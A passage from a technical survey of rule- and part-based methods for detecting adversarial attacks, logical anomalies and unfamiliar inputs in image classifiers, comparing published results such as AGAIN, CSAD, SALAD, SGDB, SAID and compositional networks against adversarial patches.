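Li and colleagues tested AGAIN on bird photographs described by 112 concepts and hospital records described by 22. It detected between 97% and 100% of the attacked inputs and let through about 97% or more of the normal ones. On birds, after the strongest attacks, about 94% of the repaired concepts were correct, compared with 79–85% for adversarially trained concept bottleneck models. AGAIN also scored 92 for rule satisfaction, compared with 39 for a plain concept bottleneck model, but this is weak evidence because the score counts the same rules that the repair enforces.

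Unusually, the attacks left the label unchanged. They removed relevant concepts, introduced irrelevant ones, or did both, so that the user would see a misleading explanation. Li and colleagues assume that an attack does not affect the predicted label, an assumption that fails when the attacker wants a wrong label.

In the toy example, suppose that an attack changes the label from "bird" to "dog" but leaves wings and feathers active. Both rules about birds fail, the probability drops to 0.135, and AGAIN raises an alarm. But the repair relies on the wrong label, so it deletes the correct wings and feathers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong label leads to wrong repairs. If the attack also suppresses wings and feathers, all three rules hold, the probability is 0.605, and AGAIN raises no alarm. This is a serious possibility in a concept bottleneck model, because an attacker can change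 the label only by changing the concepts.

The results on birds suggest the same weakness without any attack. The model classified only 62.5% of normal images correctly, so the factor graph often received a wrong label, yet AGAIN accepted nearly all normal images. Even if every normal image it flagged had a wrong label, it would have caught fewer than one in ten of the errors. Species that a classifier confuses probably share most of their listed features, in which case the rules can't distinguish them.

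### Who supplies the rules, and what breaks them

All of these systems need someone who knows the rules. Schwalbe and colleagues needed one sentence of common knowledge. Gürel and colleagues expect that experts will have to design rules for each application, and doubt that a universal recipe exists. For birds, Li and colleagues used experts' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how strongly each feature goes with each species. They turned ratings near 0 or 100 into 11,300 rules about species and features, and derived another 3,763 from correlations between the ratings of different features. This avoids writing thousands of rules by hand, but few fields have such ratings, and the graph needs rebuilding when the knowledge changes.

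Normal inputs can also break reasonable rules. Among the images that most violated the body-part rule, Schwalbe and colleagues found animals and puppets whose features Mask R-CNN had apparently confused with those of people. A puppet does have arms, so an alarm on a puppet image reflects a gap in the rule. The researchers also warn that assumptions about anatomy can carry human bias and lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, a rule that expects certain limbs could work less well for people who lack them.

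The consequences of an exception depend on the system. The body-part monitor raises an alarm at a particular place, so an operator can ignore the alarm if it is far from the vehicle's path. In KEMLP, the octagon sensor may miss a stop sign with a hidden corner while the other sensors still recognize it. AGAIN rewrites the concepts, so it could remove the feature that makes a genuine bird unusual.

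There are too many possible combinations of concepts to list all the normal ones. With 112 concepts there are 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations, and each new concept doubles the number. Rules about pairs grow far more slowly. The same 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs with each other and 22,400 pairs with the 200 species, and one more concept adds 112 pairs of the first kind and 200 of the second. Li and colleagues found that detection and repair added time on the order of milliseconds, which rose roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. However, rules about pairs are less expressive, because they can't exactly represent a condition such as a sign being a stop sign if it is both red and octagonal, when neither feature is enough alone.

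Learning the relations from data removes the need for an expert. For each pair of concepts, Sui and colleagues estimate how strongly they occur together, how strongly one implies the other and how strongly they exclude each other. The estimates start from counts in the training data, and further training refines them. ReCBM then uses the concepts it classifies as reliable to correct the others.

Sui and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds and blood cells and on synthetic data, by reversing a growing share of the concept predictions. Averaged over all shares from none to all, 76% of the concepts were right after correction, compared with 56% for the best competing method. But the test showed ReCBM where the errors were by marking every reversed concept as completely uncertain, and a real attack would not include such marks. ReCBM does reduce the influence of a concept that conflicts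 with its reliable neighbours, but the experiments included no adversarial images, so they don't show whether that would be enough. On blood cells with half the concepts reversed, label accuracy fell from 76% to 15% when ReCBM's control over which concepts to trust was removed.

Learned relations also have exceptions. If two features always appear together in the training images by coincidence, the model can learn this as a rule. Methods that learn relations between whole objects have the same problem.

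### Attacks aimed at the rules

Attackers can target a rule just as they target a model's output. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", using probes to read the concepts. Fuzzy logic gives each rule a score that mostly changes smoothly with the pixels. This smoothness helps a monitor combine weak signals, but it also lets an attacker use standard white-box attacks to find which pixel changes raise or lower the score.

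On handwritten digits and traffic signs, one version of the attack made the networks satisfy more rules than they did on the original images. Dankworth and colleagues used this version as a control in a study of adversarial training, not to evade a monitor, so they report no evasion rate. Still, the result shows that high rule compliance does not prove that an image is normal.

The body-part monitor has an obvious weak point of this kind, because an attacker could evade it by lowering the probes' scores, without having to fake a consistent person. In the earlier example, an attacker who has already hidden a person could also push the arm score from 0.8 to 0.2 and the wrist score from 0.5 to 0.1. The body-part score would then fall to 0.28 and the alarm value to 0.22, well below the threshold.

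Dankworth and colleagues point out that a rule holds trivially when the network never detects the features in the rule's "if" part. They saw this after adding a small coloured rectangle to each class of traffic sign. A network could learn to recognise the rectangle, ignore the sign, and still show high compliance with the rules. High compliance can therefore mean either that the network has sound evidence for its prediction or that it detected none of the features the rules depend on.

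An attack can also break a rule while the label stays correct. Dankworth and colleagues describe an image that the network still labels as a stop sign although the probe no longer finds an octagon. A monitor would raise an alarm about a correct answer, and an attacker could trigger many such alarms until the operators stopped trusting the monitor.

Rules that specify which parts a label requires can expose some wrong predictions. If a stop sign must be octagonal, a stop sign prediction breaks the rule when the octagon probe detects nothing, so an attacker who wants a false stop sign must also create an octagon signal. These rules help only with objects that the network wrongly reports. When an attack hides a person altogether, there is no label whose required parts can be checked, and the monitor depends on body-part signals that the same attack can suppress.

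## How well are misplaced parts and unfamiliar inputs found when nobody is attacking?

Detection is easier without an attacker, who could suppress the signals that a structural check relies on. The best detectors come close to separating correctly assembled products from faulty ones when the lighting and camera stay the same, but lose much of this ability when either changes. More general detectors of unfamiliar inputs recognise images that look nothing like the training data, but miss many unfamiliar images that resemble it.

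### Five products with rules

The standard test for assembled products is MVTec LOCO, a dataset that Paul Bergmann and colleagues described in 2022. The software company MVTec offers it for non-commercial use. The dataset's 3,644 images show five products: a breakfast box, a juice bottle, a box of pushpins, a bag of screws, and a pair of splicing connectors joined by a cable. The training and validation images show only correct products, because real faults are rare and varied.

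The test images also contain two types of fault. A structural anomaly is local damage, such as a dent or a scratch. A logical anomaly is a broken part configuration, where each part looks fine but the image breaks a rule about which parts are present, how many there are, where they lie or how they combine. For example, each of the 15 compartments in the pushpin box must hold exactly one pushpin, and a bottle of cherry juice must have a picture of cherries on it. The task is simpler than defending a classifier in one respect, because the product is known in advance and there is no predicted label to verify.

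Detectors designed for damage do badly on logical anomalies. PatchCore, a widely used one, stores activations from small regions of normal images and measures how far each region of a new image is from its nearest match. It can miss a missing nut in a bag of screws because every region of the image still looks normal. *CSAD* (Hsieh and Lai, 2024) reports that PatchCore's AUROC was 89.3% for structural anomalies and 73.9% for logical ones, and only 57.8% for logical anomalies in the screw bag.

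### Counting pixels by component

CSAD first divides each image into components, without hand-drawn outlines. An image-tagging model proposes words for the objects in a normal image, and a person deletes unhelpful ones such as "attach". A large segmentation model then outlines the regions that match the remaining words. The word "screw" can't distinguish long screws from short ones, so CSAD also groups the outlined pieces by their activations in a pretrained convolutional network. It averages these activations over several rotations of each piece so that a screw stays in its group whichever way it points.

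This procedure is slow and sometimes produces a wrong map. Hsieh and Lai discard maps with unusual proportions and use the rest to train a small segmentation network, which takes activations from a WideResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet as input. During training they paste extra components into the images, because otherwise the network might learn to identify a component by its usual position and then mislabel misplaced ones.

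CSAD summarises each finished map as a histogram **h**, which lists the share of the image's pixels that belongs to each component. It compares this with normal images using the Mahalanobis distance:

M(**h**) = √[(**h** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**)],

where **μ** is the average histogram of the normal images and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the shares vary and how they vary together. If the shares vary independently, M is the square root of the sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. A small change in a share that hardly ever varies therefore counts for more than a large change in an unstable one.

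The histogram records which parts appear together and how much of each there is, but not where they are, so a cable in the wrong socket leaves it unchanged. CSAD therefore also divides the map into a grid, computes a histogram for each cell and joins these into one list, called the patch histogram.

Suppose a cable normally covers 3% of the image in the upper left quarter and 3% in the lower right. Its share in each quarter varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. In a faulty product, the right end of the cable goes to the upper right instead. The cable still covers 6% of the image, so the simple histogram gives a distance of 0. In the patch histogram, two quarters each deviate by 3 percentage points, or six standard deviations, so the distance is √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5. The patch histogram would still miss a cable that moved within one quarter, so the cell size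 limits how small a displacement it can detect.

A separate part of CSAD detects damage using small networks trained to reproduce a pretrained network's activations on normal images. They reproduce those activations poorly where an image is abnormal. CSAD standardises the scores from both parts and adds them. Its AUROC was 96.7% for logical anomalies and 94.0% for structural ones, averaging 95.3%. For logical anomalies in the screw bag, it was 99.9%.

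### Learning what a correct map looks like

A histogram discards the components' shapes and most information about their positions. In *SALAD*, Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025) instead trained networks on the whole component map. To make the maps, they clustered the activations of DINO, a transformer trained without labels, into six groups. These groups had rough edges, so a segmentation model supplied precise outlines, and each outlined region took the label of the group that covered most of it. A small network then learned to produce the map directly from an image. Most of its training maps label each component correctly, and the maps it produces have fewer errors than the ones it learned from.

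SALAD also has to learn what a wrong map looks like without any examples of faulty products. It creates its own by corrupting correct maps in three ways:

- it erases a component and fills the gap with a neighbouring one;
- it inserts a component from another image;
- it pastes a random component label over an irregular area.

One network learns to restore the original map, and another compares the corrupted map with the restored one and marks the abnormal regions. If a pushpin is missing, the first network should restore it in the map and the second should mark the empty compartment. The highest value in the marked map is the composition score.

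SALAD adds two other scores. One comes from an existing damage detector. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the average activations inside each component and the averages in normal images, which can reveal a component with the wrong appearance. The combined AUROC was 96.1%, with 96.5% for logical anomalies and 95.7% for structural ones.

Removing the composition score lowered the result for logical anomalies by 3.5 points, to 93.0%. The learned map helps, but the other two scores already detect most of the faults. The choice of pretrained network matters about as much. When Fučka and colleagues computed the component averages from ResNet-50 activations, the overall AUROC fell from 96.1% to 92.7%.

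### The 2026 results and what they require

Newer methods mostly differ in how much information a person has to supply. *LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) only requires a person to name the components. A version of DINOv3 that represents text and image tiles in the same way then assigns each tile to the closest name. LogiCo replaces each tile's activations with the average for its component, and a network learns to rebuild the original activations even when the component map contains errors. LogiCo's average AUROC was 96.3%. It needed a separate module, which examines only the component map, to detect incorrect numbers of components. Without that module, the AUROC for logical anomalies fell from 96.5% to 90.1%.

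Other methods need no training. *UniSLAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared pooled activations from two pretrained networks with those of normal images, and reached 93.1%. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added part counts from a segmentation model prompted with written names. It reached 92.5%, but only 77.2% on logical anomalies in the screw bag, where the parts are small and nearly identical. *ObjectCore* (2026) needs only a few normal images, because it matches the objects in a test image with those in the most similar normal one.

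At the other extreme, *SGDB* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used images with annotated components and a written list of requirements for each product. It reached 98.2% on logical anomalies and did not test structural ones.

| Method | What it needs besides normal images | Logical | Structural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD (2024) | corrected tags and settings for each product | 96.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
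| SALAD (2025) | nothing | 96.5% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| SALAD with better maps (2025) | some component outlines drawn by hand | 98.7% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| LogiCo (2026) | component names | 96.5% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| UniSLAD (2026) | nothing, not even training | not listed | not listed | 93.1% |
| Calibrated fusion (2026) | component names, no training | 89.0% | 95.9% | 92.5% |
| SGDB (2026) | component annotations and written rules | 98.2% | not tested | – |

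Hand-drawn outlines improved SALAD's result for logical anomalies by 2.2 points, more than any of the 2026 methods improved on SALAD without annotations. Inaccurate component maps evidently cause many of the remaining errors.

Differences of a point or two between methods mean little, because results vary about as much when other researchers run the same code. Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 93.2% for SALAD and 92.9% for CSAD, well below the published figures. When Ji and colleagues ran SALAD and LogiCo on logical anomalies, SALAD scored 96.4% and LogiCo 94.5%.

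### The right number of screws, but one too long

A bag can contain the right number of screws, nuts and washers and still be faulty because one screw is too long. A detector that only counts parts will miss this. A component map shows the screw's length, but a network trained on such maps may not measure it accurately enough.

In SGDB, one network identifies and counts the parts, while a separate component measures their positions and lengths. SGDB then assigns each measurement to a nearby part of the same type. If a part has no matching measurement, SGDB still counts it but reports its geometry as unavailable.

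People write the rules about counts, but the permitted ranges for lengths and positions come from normal images. If a measurement m should lie between L and U, its penalty is

r = max(0, L − m, m − U) / b,

where b is a scale fitted to normal images. The penalty is zero within the range and grows steadily outside it. In one test image, a screw measured 428 pixels when the permitted range was 196 to 363. It exceeded the limit by 65 pixels, and SGDB raised an alarm that named the screw's length as the reason.

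Ji and colleagues tested how much measurement matters by changing only the source of the geometry, while keeping the recognised parts and the rules the same. The AUROC on the screw bag rose from 85.0% with lengths predicted by the recognition network to 98.9% with separate measurements.

Measuring parts from their outlines can fail when two screws touch, because their outlines can merge and a neat fragment of the merged shape gives a plausible but wrong length. SGDB therefore replaces an initial measurement only if each part of that type has its own complete outline. Without this precaution, the average for logical anomalies fell from 98.2% to 96.6%.

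Ji and colleagues also used VID-AD, a newer benchmark of 7,895 images with ten scenes and five sets of capture conditions. Some of its rules concern lengths, such as the ratio between two pieces of tape. SGDB averaged 93.6% and SALAD 69.7%. SALAD scored 43.0% on scenes with ropes and 23.8% on scenes with balls, which means it usually rated faulty scenes as more normal than correct ones.

The comparison favours SGDB because it had annotated components and written rules. Ji and colleagues also inspected the public test images while developing their method, so it could perform worse on new products.

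The false positive rates in these tests show how hard it is to set a threshold. SGDB set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of a separate set of normal images. Its false positive rate was 1.4% on MVTec LOCO but 11.4% on VID-AD, where each task had only ten images for setting the threshold. With ten images, the 95th percentile is the highest score. If new normal images are similar to those ten, about one in eleven (9%) will exceed it by chance.

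### A darker photograph of the same product

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested whether detectors ignore changes in brightness and camera distance, which don't remove or misplace parts. They left some MVTec LOCO test images as they were, darkened others by 20%, 40% or 60%, and shrank the rest by 5%, 10% or 15%, filling the border with the colours at the edge. They assigned these conditions at random 100 times and averaged the results.

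| Detector | Original images | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Classifier trained on artificial faults | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The figures are AUROCs for logical anomalies. Under mixed conditions, SALAD did worse than PatchCore, which was never designed for such faults.

CSAD and SALAD failed in different ways. When Efe and Temizel tested one altered condition at a time, CSAD averaged only 75.0%, so it had trouble distinguishing correct from faulty products even when every image had the same alteration. Its use of histograms to measure part areas may explain why. Shrinking each side of an image by 15% reduces the area of every part to 0.85² = 72% of the original, while removing one of four identical parts reduces their total area to 75%. Moving the camera back can therefore change the measured area about as much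 as removing a part.

SALAD did better under a single condition, with 85.6%, but its scores rose and fell with the conditions, so no single threshold worked for all of them. An operator who monitors the lighting and camera position could set a separate threshold for each condition, which would help SALAD much more than CSAD.

SALAD might have done even worse if its component maps had been computed from the altered images. The network that makes these maps is not public, so Efe and Temizel used existing maps of the unaltered images. The composition score therefore stayed the same, and the whole decline came from the two scores that depend directly on the activations.

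Efe and Temizel developed the classifier in the last row of the table. A person describes the correct product, a language model lists 20 ways to violate the description, and an image editor creates the violations in normal photographs. A person then removes the failed edits, and a network learns to distinguish normal products from each type of fault. The anomaly score is the total probability the network assigns to the faults. Products with several correct versions get several normal classes, so that the network doesn't accept every pairing of juice and fruit picture. Splitting the normal class this way added 2.0 points in a version with more varied training images.

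The version in the table was trained on images without changes in brightness or size, so training on the test conditions doesn't explain its robustness. Efe and Temizel suggest that it is robust because it compares evidence for a fault with evidence for a normal product, whereas a distance from normal images can grow with any change in appearance. They didn't test this explanation. Both alterations were also artificial, and real low light adds noise and uneven illumination.

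### Sparse features and the predicted class

A factory wants its detector to ignore a darker photograph, but the operator of a general image classifier may want an alarm for the same photograph, because the classifier is more likely to mislabel images unlike its training data. A general classifier also covers many kinds of object, so a single model of the normal product isn't enough.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes SAID, a method that uses a classifier's predicted class to choose what to compare an input with. SAID uses a separate sparse autoencoder trained on each of several layers of the classifier. Each autoencoder keeps only the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the autoencoders kept 128 of 2,048 features in two earlier layers and 384 in two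 later ones.

They then ran the training images through the autoencoders and stored the average feature vector for each class at each layer. For a new image x with predicted class ĉ, the score is

S(x) = (1/|L|) Σ_l **z**_l · **μ**_ĉ,l / (‖**z**_l‖ ‖**μ**_ĉ,l‖),

where L is the set of layers, **z**_l is the image's feature vector at layer l and **μ**_ĉ,l is the stored average. Each term is a cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the active features and ignores their overall strength. SAID flags the image if the average over the layers is below a threshold.

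Suppose that a layer has only three features, for fur, whiskers and wheels, and that the average for "cat" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). An image with features (4, 3, 0) has the same proportions as the average, so it scores 1. Another image, also classified as a cat, has features (3, 0, 4). It scores 2.4/5 = 0.48 because it has a wheel and no whiskers.

The score depends on which features are active together and how strongly, but not on where they are, so a cat with its whiskers above its ears would pass if the same features responded in the same proportions.

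Karmacharya and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar data and compared SAID with seven other methods. The table gives the AUROC for five of the eight unfamiliar datasets, and the average over all eight. "Best other" is the competing method that did best on each dataset, except in the last row, where it is the single method with the best average.

| Unfamiliar images | ViT: SAID | ViT: best other | ResNet-50: SAID | ResNet-50: best other |
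|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 72.6% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 72.5% |
| NINCO | 87.3% | 87.2% | 78.4% | 81.9% |
| Textures | 95.3% | 92.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.6% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 98.2% | 95.0% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Average of eight sets | 92.4% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 89.3% |

On the transformer, SAID averaged three points better than any other method. But most of this gain came from digits, clothing, textures and medical images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. On SSB-Hard, whose categories closely resemble those in ImageNet, SAID only matched the best alternative. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 84% of the images in SSB-Hard. On ResNet-50, SAID's average was almost no better than the alternatives, and on SSB-Hard it was eight points behind.

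Some of the benefit comes from using several layers rather than from sparse features. SAID did better on every set with several layers than with the last layer alone. Textures and artificially corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, and NINCO stood out most in the last. A simpler method that compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the training data gained even more from the additional layers, but it still did worse than SAID overall, so sparse features help too.

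Karmacharya and colleagues also checked whether the active features made sense to a person. A vision-language model named each feature after the training images that activated it most, then judged whether the names fitted new images. The names fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. The names can help an operator understand an alarm, but they aren't used to calculate the score. The experiments don't show how the features respond to adversarial perturbations.

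### Rangoli, roads and sleeping cats

A simpler test needs no autoencoder. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, took the activations just before the final classifier in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network. They averaged them over 100 images of a concept and scaled the result to sum to 1, which gave a typical pattern Q. They scaled each new image's activations in the same way to get P, and compared the two using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

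D(P‖Q) = Σ_k P_k ln(P_k / Q_k)

The divergence is zero when the patterns are identical and rises when the image relies on neurons that the concept rarely uses. For example, if Q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and P is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the divergence is 0.5 × ln 6, or about 0.9 nats.

Images of cats, dogs and cars, which are all in ImageNet, stayed close to the pattern for their own concept. Rangoli (decorative South Asian floor patterns) and microscope images, which are not ImageNet classes, varied much more around their own averages, and the networks gave them many unrelated labels. Measuring this variation requires a collection of images already grouped by concept. A detector that receives a single unfamiliar image has no average for its concept, so it has to compare the image with the class the network predicts, as SAID does.

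Ponde and colleagues also examined changes within a concept. Photographs of Turkish roads differed clearly from the average for Indian roads, but standing cats were about as close to the average for sleeping cats as other sleeping cats were. This is convenient for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a standing cat is normal. But it suggests that misplaced parts may be hard to detect, because the activations barely changed even though standing and sleeping cats have their limbs arranged differently. ResNet-50's poor results on the rearranged animal pictures of Doshi and colleagues are consistent with this.

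### Familiar parts on unfamiliar birds

Part prototypes are a more direct way to compare an unfamiliar object with known parts. A prototype is a learned activation vector that represents a small region typical of a class, such as a bird's neck. ProtoPNet, a classifier that learns prototypes without part labels, compares each prototype with every location in the feature map and bases its classification on the best matches.

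Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, trained ProtoPNet on 150 bird species and used the distance to the nearest prototype to detect images of anything else. The AUROC was 95.8% for photographs of house numbers but only 69.1% for 50 species absent from training.

The second result is unsurprising given how the score works. An unfamiliar bird has a beak, wings and a neck, and some of them probably resemble those of a familiar species. The nearest prototype shows only that the image contains something familiar. It doesn't test whether the parts belong to the same species or are in the right places. Checking the combination of parts might work better, but Sinhamahapatra and colleagues did not try it.

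The prototypes were also unreliable labels for parts. One that appeared to represent a blackbird's neck matched eyes and beaks in other pictures, and several represented only the background. In a study of prototypes for everyday objects, all 15 participants found a prototype useful for identifying its class in only 27% of cases. A rule that requires a neck prototype and a wing prototype together would be hard to trust if neither reliably matches its part.

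### How many alarms are real

If a share π of inputs is bad, and the detector catches a share d of them with a false positive rate of f, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

A detector that catches 90% of bad inputs and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones has an AUROC of about 96.5%, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. This is SALAD's published result for logical anomalies. If one input in a thousand is bad, 100,000 inputs include 100 bad ones, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so only 90 of its 10,080 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

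At the same detection rate, lowering the false positive rate to the 1.4% that SGDB achieved on MVTec LOCO would raise this share to about 6%. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. Estimating such a low rate requires thousands of normal images, far more than the ten per task used to set SGDB's thresholds on VID-AD.

On the vision transformer, SAID detects about 74% of unfamiliar inputs on average at a false positive rate of 5%. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, about 1.5% of SAID's alarms are real. That share drops to 0.3% when the unfamiliar inputs are images like those in SSB-Hard.

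A much larger share of alarms is correct where faults are common. If 5% of products are faulty, 32% of the alarms are correct for the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate. A factory could send every flagged product to a person or a slower test, but this error rate would be too high for a vehicle that brakes at every alarm.

Lasting changes are easier to detect than isolated bad inputs, because an operator can watch the number of alarms. With 1,000 independent normal images a day and a false positive rate of 10%, the detector raises about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If a new camera increases the rate to 15%, the expected number rises to 150, more than five standard deviations above normal. The operator would notice the change within a day, even though most of the alarms would still look like false ones.

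## Can a learned layout of parts locate an adversarial patch?

An adversarial patch covers only part of an object. A network that stores where the parts of each class normally lie can find the region that doesn't fit, ignore it and classify the object from the rest. Such networks have resisted patches far better than ordinary networks, at least when attackers could only query them. Other defences segment an object's parts before classifying it, or look for a suspicious region without identifying any parts.

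### Part types, layouts and outliers

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a network designed to recognise objects that are partly hidden behind other things. An adversarial patch also hides part of the scene, but an attacker chooses its texture and position. The network keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier but replaces the layers that compute the label with a statistical model of the activations.

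The model starts from part types, which it learns without part labels. Kortylewski and colleagues take the activation vector **f**_i at every position i in the training images, scale it to length 1 and cluster the results. Vectors in one cluster tend to come from image regions that look alike, such as the top of a bicycle wheel, the side of a school bus or the tail fin of an aeroplane. Each cluster k has a centre **μ**_k, also of length 1, and the fit between a vector and a type is

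p(**f**_i | k) = exp(σ **μ**_k · **f**_i) / Z,

where Z is a constant and σ is 30. The fit is very selective. A vector with a similarity of 0.9 to one centre and 0.6 to another fits the first e⁹, or about 8,100, times better.

Each class y then stores a layout, a weight α for every type at every position. The weights at one position add up to 1, and together they give the likelihood of the activations there:

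p(**f**_i | y) = Σ_k α_{i,k,y} p(**f**_i | k)

In the layout for a car seen from the side, for example, the wheel types have high weights near the bottom corners. A car seen from the front needs a different layout, so each class has four layouts, and the network uses the one that fits the image best. After training, the four layouts for cars, buses and bicycles corresponded closely to different viewpoints.

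An outlier model covers everything that isn't the object. It has the same form, but its weights β_k don't depend on position:

p(**f**_i | outlier) = Σ_k β_k p(**f**_i | k)

Kortylewski and colleagues fit these weights to photographs that contain none of the objects of interest. They use five outlier models, some of which suit plain surfaces and others textured ones, and take the best fit. At each position the network compares the class layout with the outlier model and keeps the better explanation. The score for a class is the sum over all positions:

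S_y = Σ_i max{ ln[(1 − π) p(**f**_i | y)], ln[π p(**f**_i | outlier)] },

where π is a fixed guess at how often something hides the object. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The logarithm of the second likelihood divided by the first is the occlusion score, and a map of these scores shows where the obstacle lies.

### One location on a car

Suppose there are only three part types, π is 0.5, and the position is where a car's front wheel should be.

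| Part type | Weight in the car layout | Weight in the outlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Window | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Dense texture | 0.02 | 0.70 |

In a normal image, the vector there has a similarity of 0.9 to the wheel centre and 0.6 to the other two. Only the closest type matters, so the car layout explains the vector 0.90/0.10 = 9 times better than the outlier model does. The occlusion score is −ln 9 ≈ −2.2, and the network classifies the position as part of the car.

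Now a patch covers the wheel, and the vector is closest to dense texture. The outlier model explains this vector about 35 times better than the car layout does, giving an occlusion score of 3.5, so the network treats the position as hidden. The outlier model limits the drop in the car's score at this position to ln(0.90/0.70), or 0.25 nats, compared with 3.8 nats without it.

The outlier model also limits how much a patch can help a wrong class. Suppose the patch shows a wheel at a position where the bicycle layout gives wheels a weight of 0.90 and the car layout gives them almost none. The car's score at that position can't fall below the outlier value of 0.10, so the bicycle gains at most ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 nats on the car there. A patch over a tenth of the positions must therefore outweigh the evidence from the other nine tenths. The limit is looser for features that are common in the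 wrong class but rare in the outlier model, and an informed attacker would look for those. A patch also disturbs positions just outside its edge, because their receptive fields overlap it.

The method requires the object to sit near its usual position in the layout, because a badly centred crop can make normal parts look misplaced. The layout also has to keep describing normal activations. When Kortylewski and colleagues trained one version only to give correct labels, without the terms that keep its types and layouts close to the training activations, its average accuracy on vehicles with varying amounts of cover fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, compared with 83.4% for the ordinary network it was built on.

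Versions with VGG-16 as the underlying network located obstacles better than versions with ResNet-50 or ResNeXt, a related design. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that activations in the newer networks change less when something covers the object, which helps classification but makes the obstacle harder to locate. In an earlier paper of the same name, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) found that textured boxes were harder to locate than white or noisy ones, and adversarial patches are usually textured.

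### Patches on vehicles

Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested compositional networks against two black-box attacks. Texture PatchAttack starts from a dictionary of textures, each optimised to be classified as a particular class. For each image, it trains a small network to choose a texture, which piece of it to use and where to put it. Sparse-RS runs a random search of up to 10,000 steps for a patch position and pixel values that fool the network under attack.

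The test images came from PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes, and the patches could cover up to 10% of each image. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified images that were misclassified after each attack.

| Network | Accuracy on normal images | Texture PatchAttack, one patch | Texture PatchAttack, four patches | Sparse-RS, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
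| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 96.0% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| Compositional network | 98.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% | 18.0% |

The compositional network was trained without patches and lost almost no accuracy on normal images. The adversarially trained network it was compared with might have done better with a harder training set. It was trained on weaker attacks, which placed patches at random, because Cosgrove and colleagues thought training on the stronger ones would take too much computation.

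Splitting the same total area into more patches helped the attacker. With eight patches, Texture PatchAttack succeeded against the compositional network 49.2% of the time. Small patches have more edge for their area, so they probably disturb more of the surrounding activations. A single patch covering half the image succeeded 71.8% of the time.

The occlusion maps located most patches at a low threshold. In one image, the patches showed wheels, and the network still assigned them to the outlier model. A check on co-occurrence alone would probably have accepted wheels on a vehicle, so a stored layout may catch patches that such a check would miss. However, the maps also marked background and unusual details. Cosgrove and colleagues propose that a system could answer "uncertain" when much of an object seems hidden, but they didn't measure how often this would happen with normal images, where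 a lamp post in front of a car should raise the score much as a patch does.

All of these attacks were black-box. Cosgrove and colleagues chose them because they apply to any architecture and seem more likely in practice. But a compositional network is differentiable from the pixels to the label, so standard white-box attacks would also work on it without modification, and the success rates in the table don't show how well the network would resist them.

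### The cost on traffic signs

A layout of generic parts works poorly when classes share most of their parts. Speed-limit signs, for example, differ only in their digits. On German traffic signs, VGG-16 classified 95.2% of normal images correctly, while the compositional network classified only 61.7% correctly.

To make the part types more specific, Cosgrove and colleagues trained the convolutional layers to predict the class from single positions, using the most confident position in each image. Clusters for the "30" and "70" signs then replaced clusters that several signs shared, and accuracy rose to 75.9%. In another version, an ordinary network classifies the image first, and the compositional network classifies it only if the ordinary network's confidence is below a threshold.

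The table shows the results for Texture PatchAttack with patches covering at most 1% of the image. The last column is the share of all images still classified correctly under attack, calculated as normal accuracy times the share of attacks that failed.

| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.2% | 90.1% | 9% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 79.9% | 19% |
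| Compositional network | 61.7% | 23.7% | 47% |
| With more specific part types | 75.9% | 40.6% | 45% |
| Also with an ordinary network, threshold 0.99 | 85.1% | 36.4% | 54% |
| Also with an ordinary network, threshold 0.95 | 93.0% | 64.4% | 33% |

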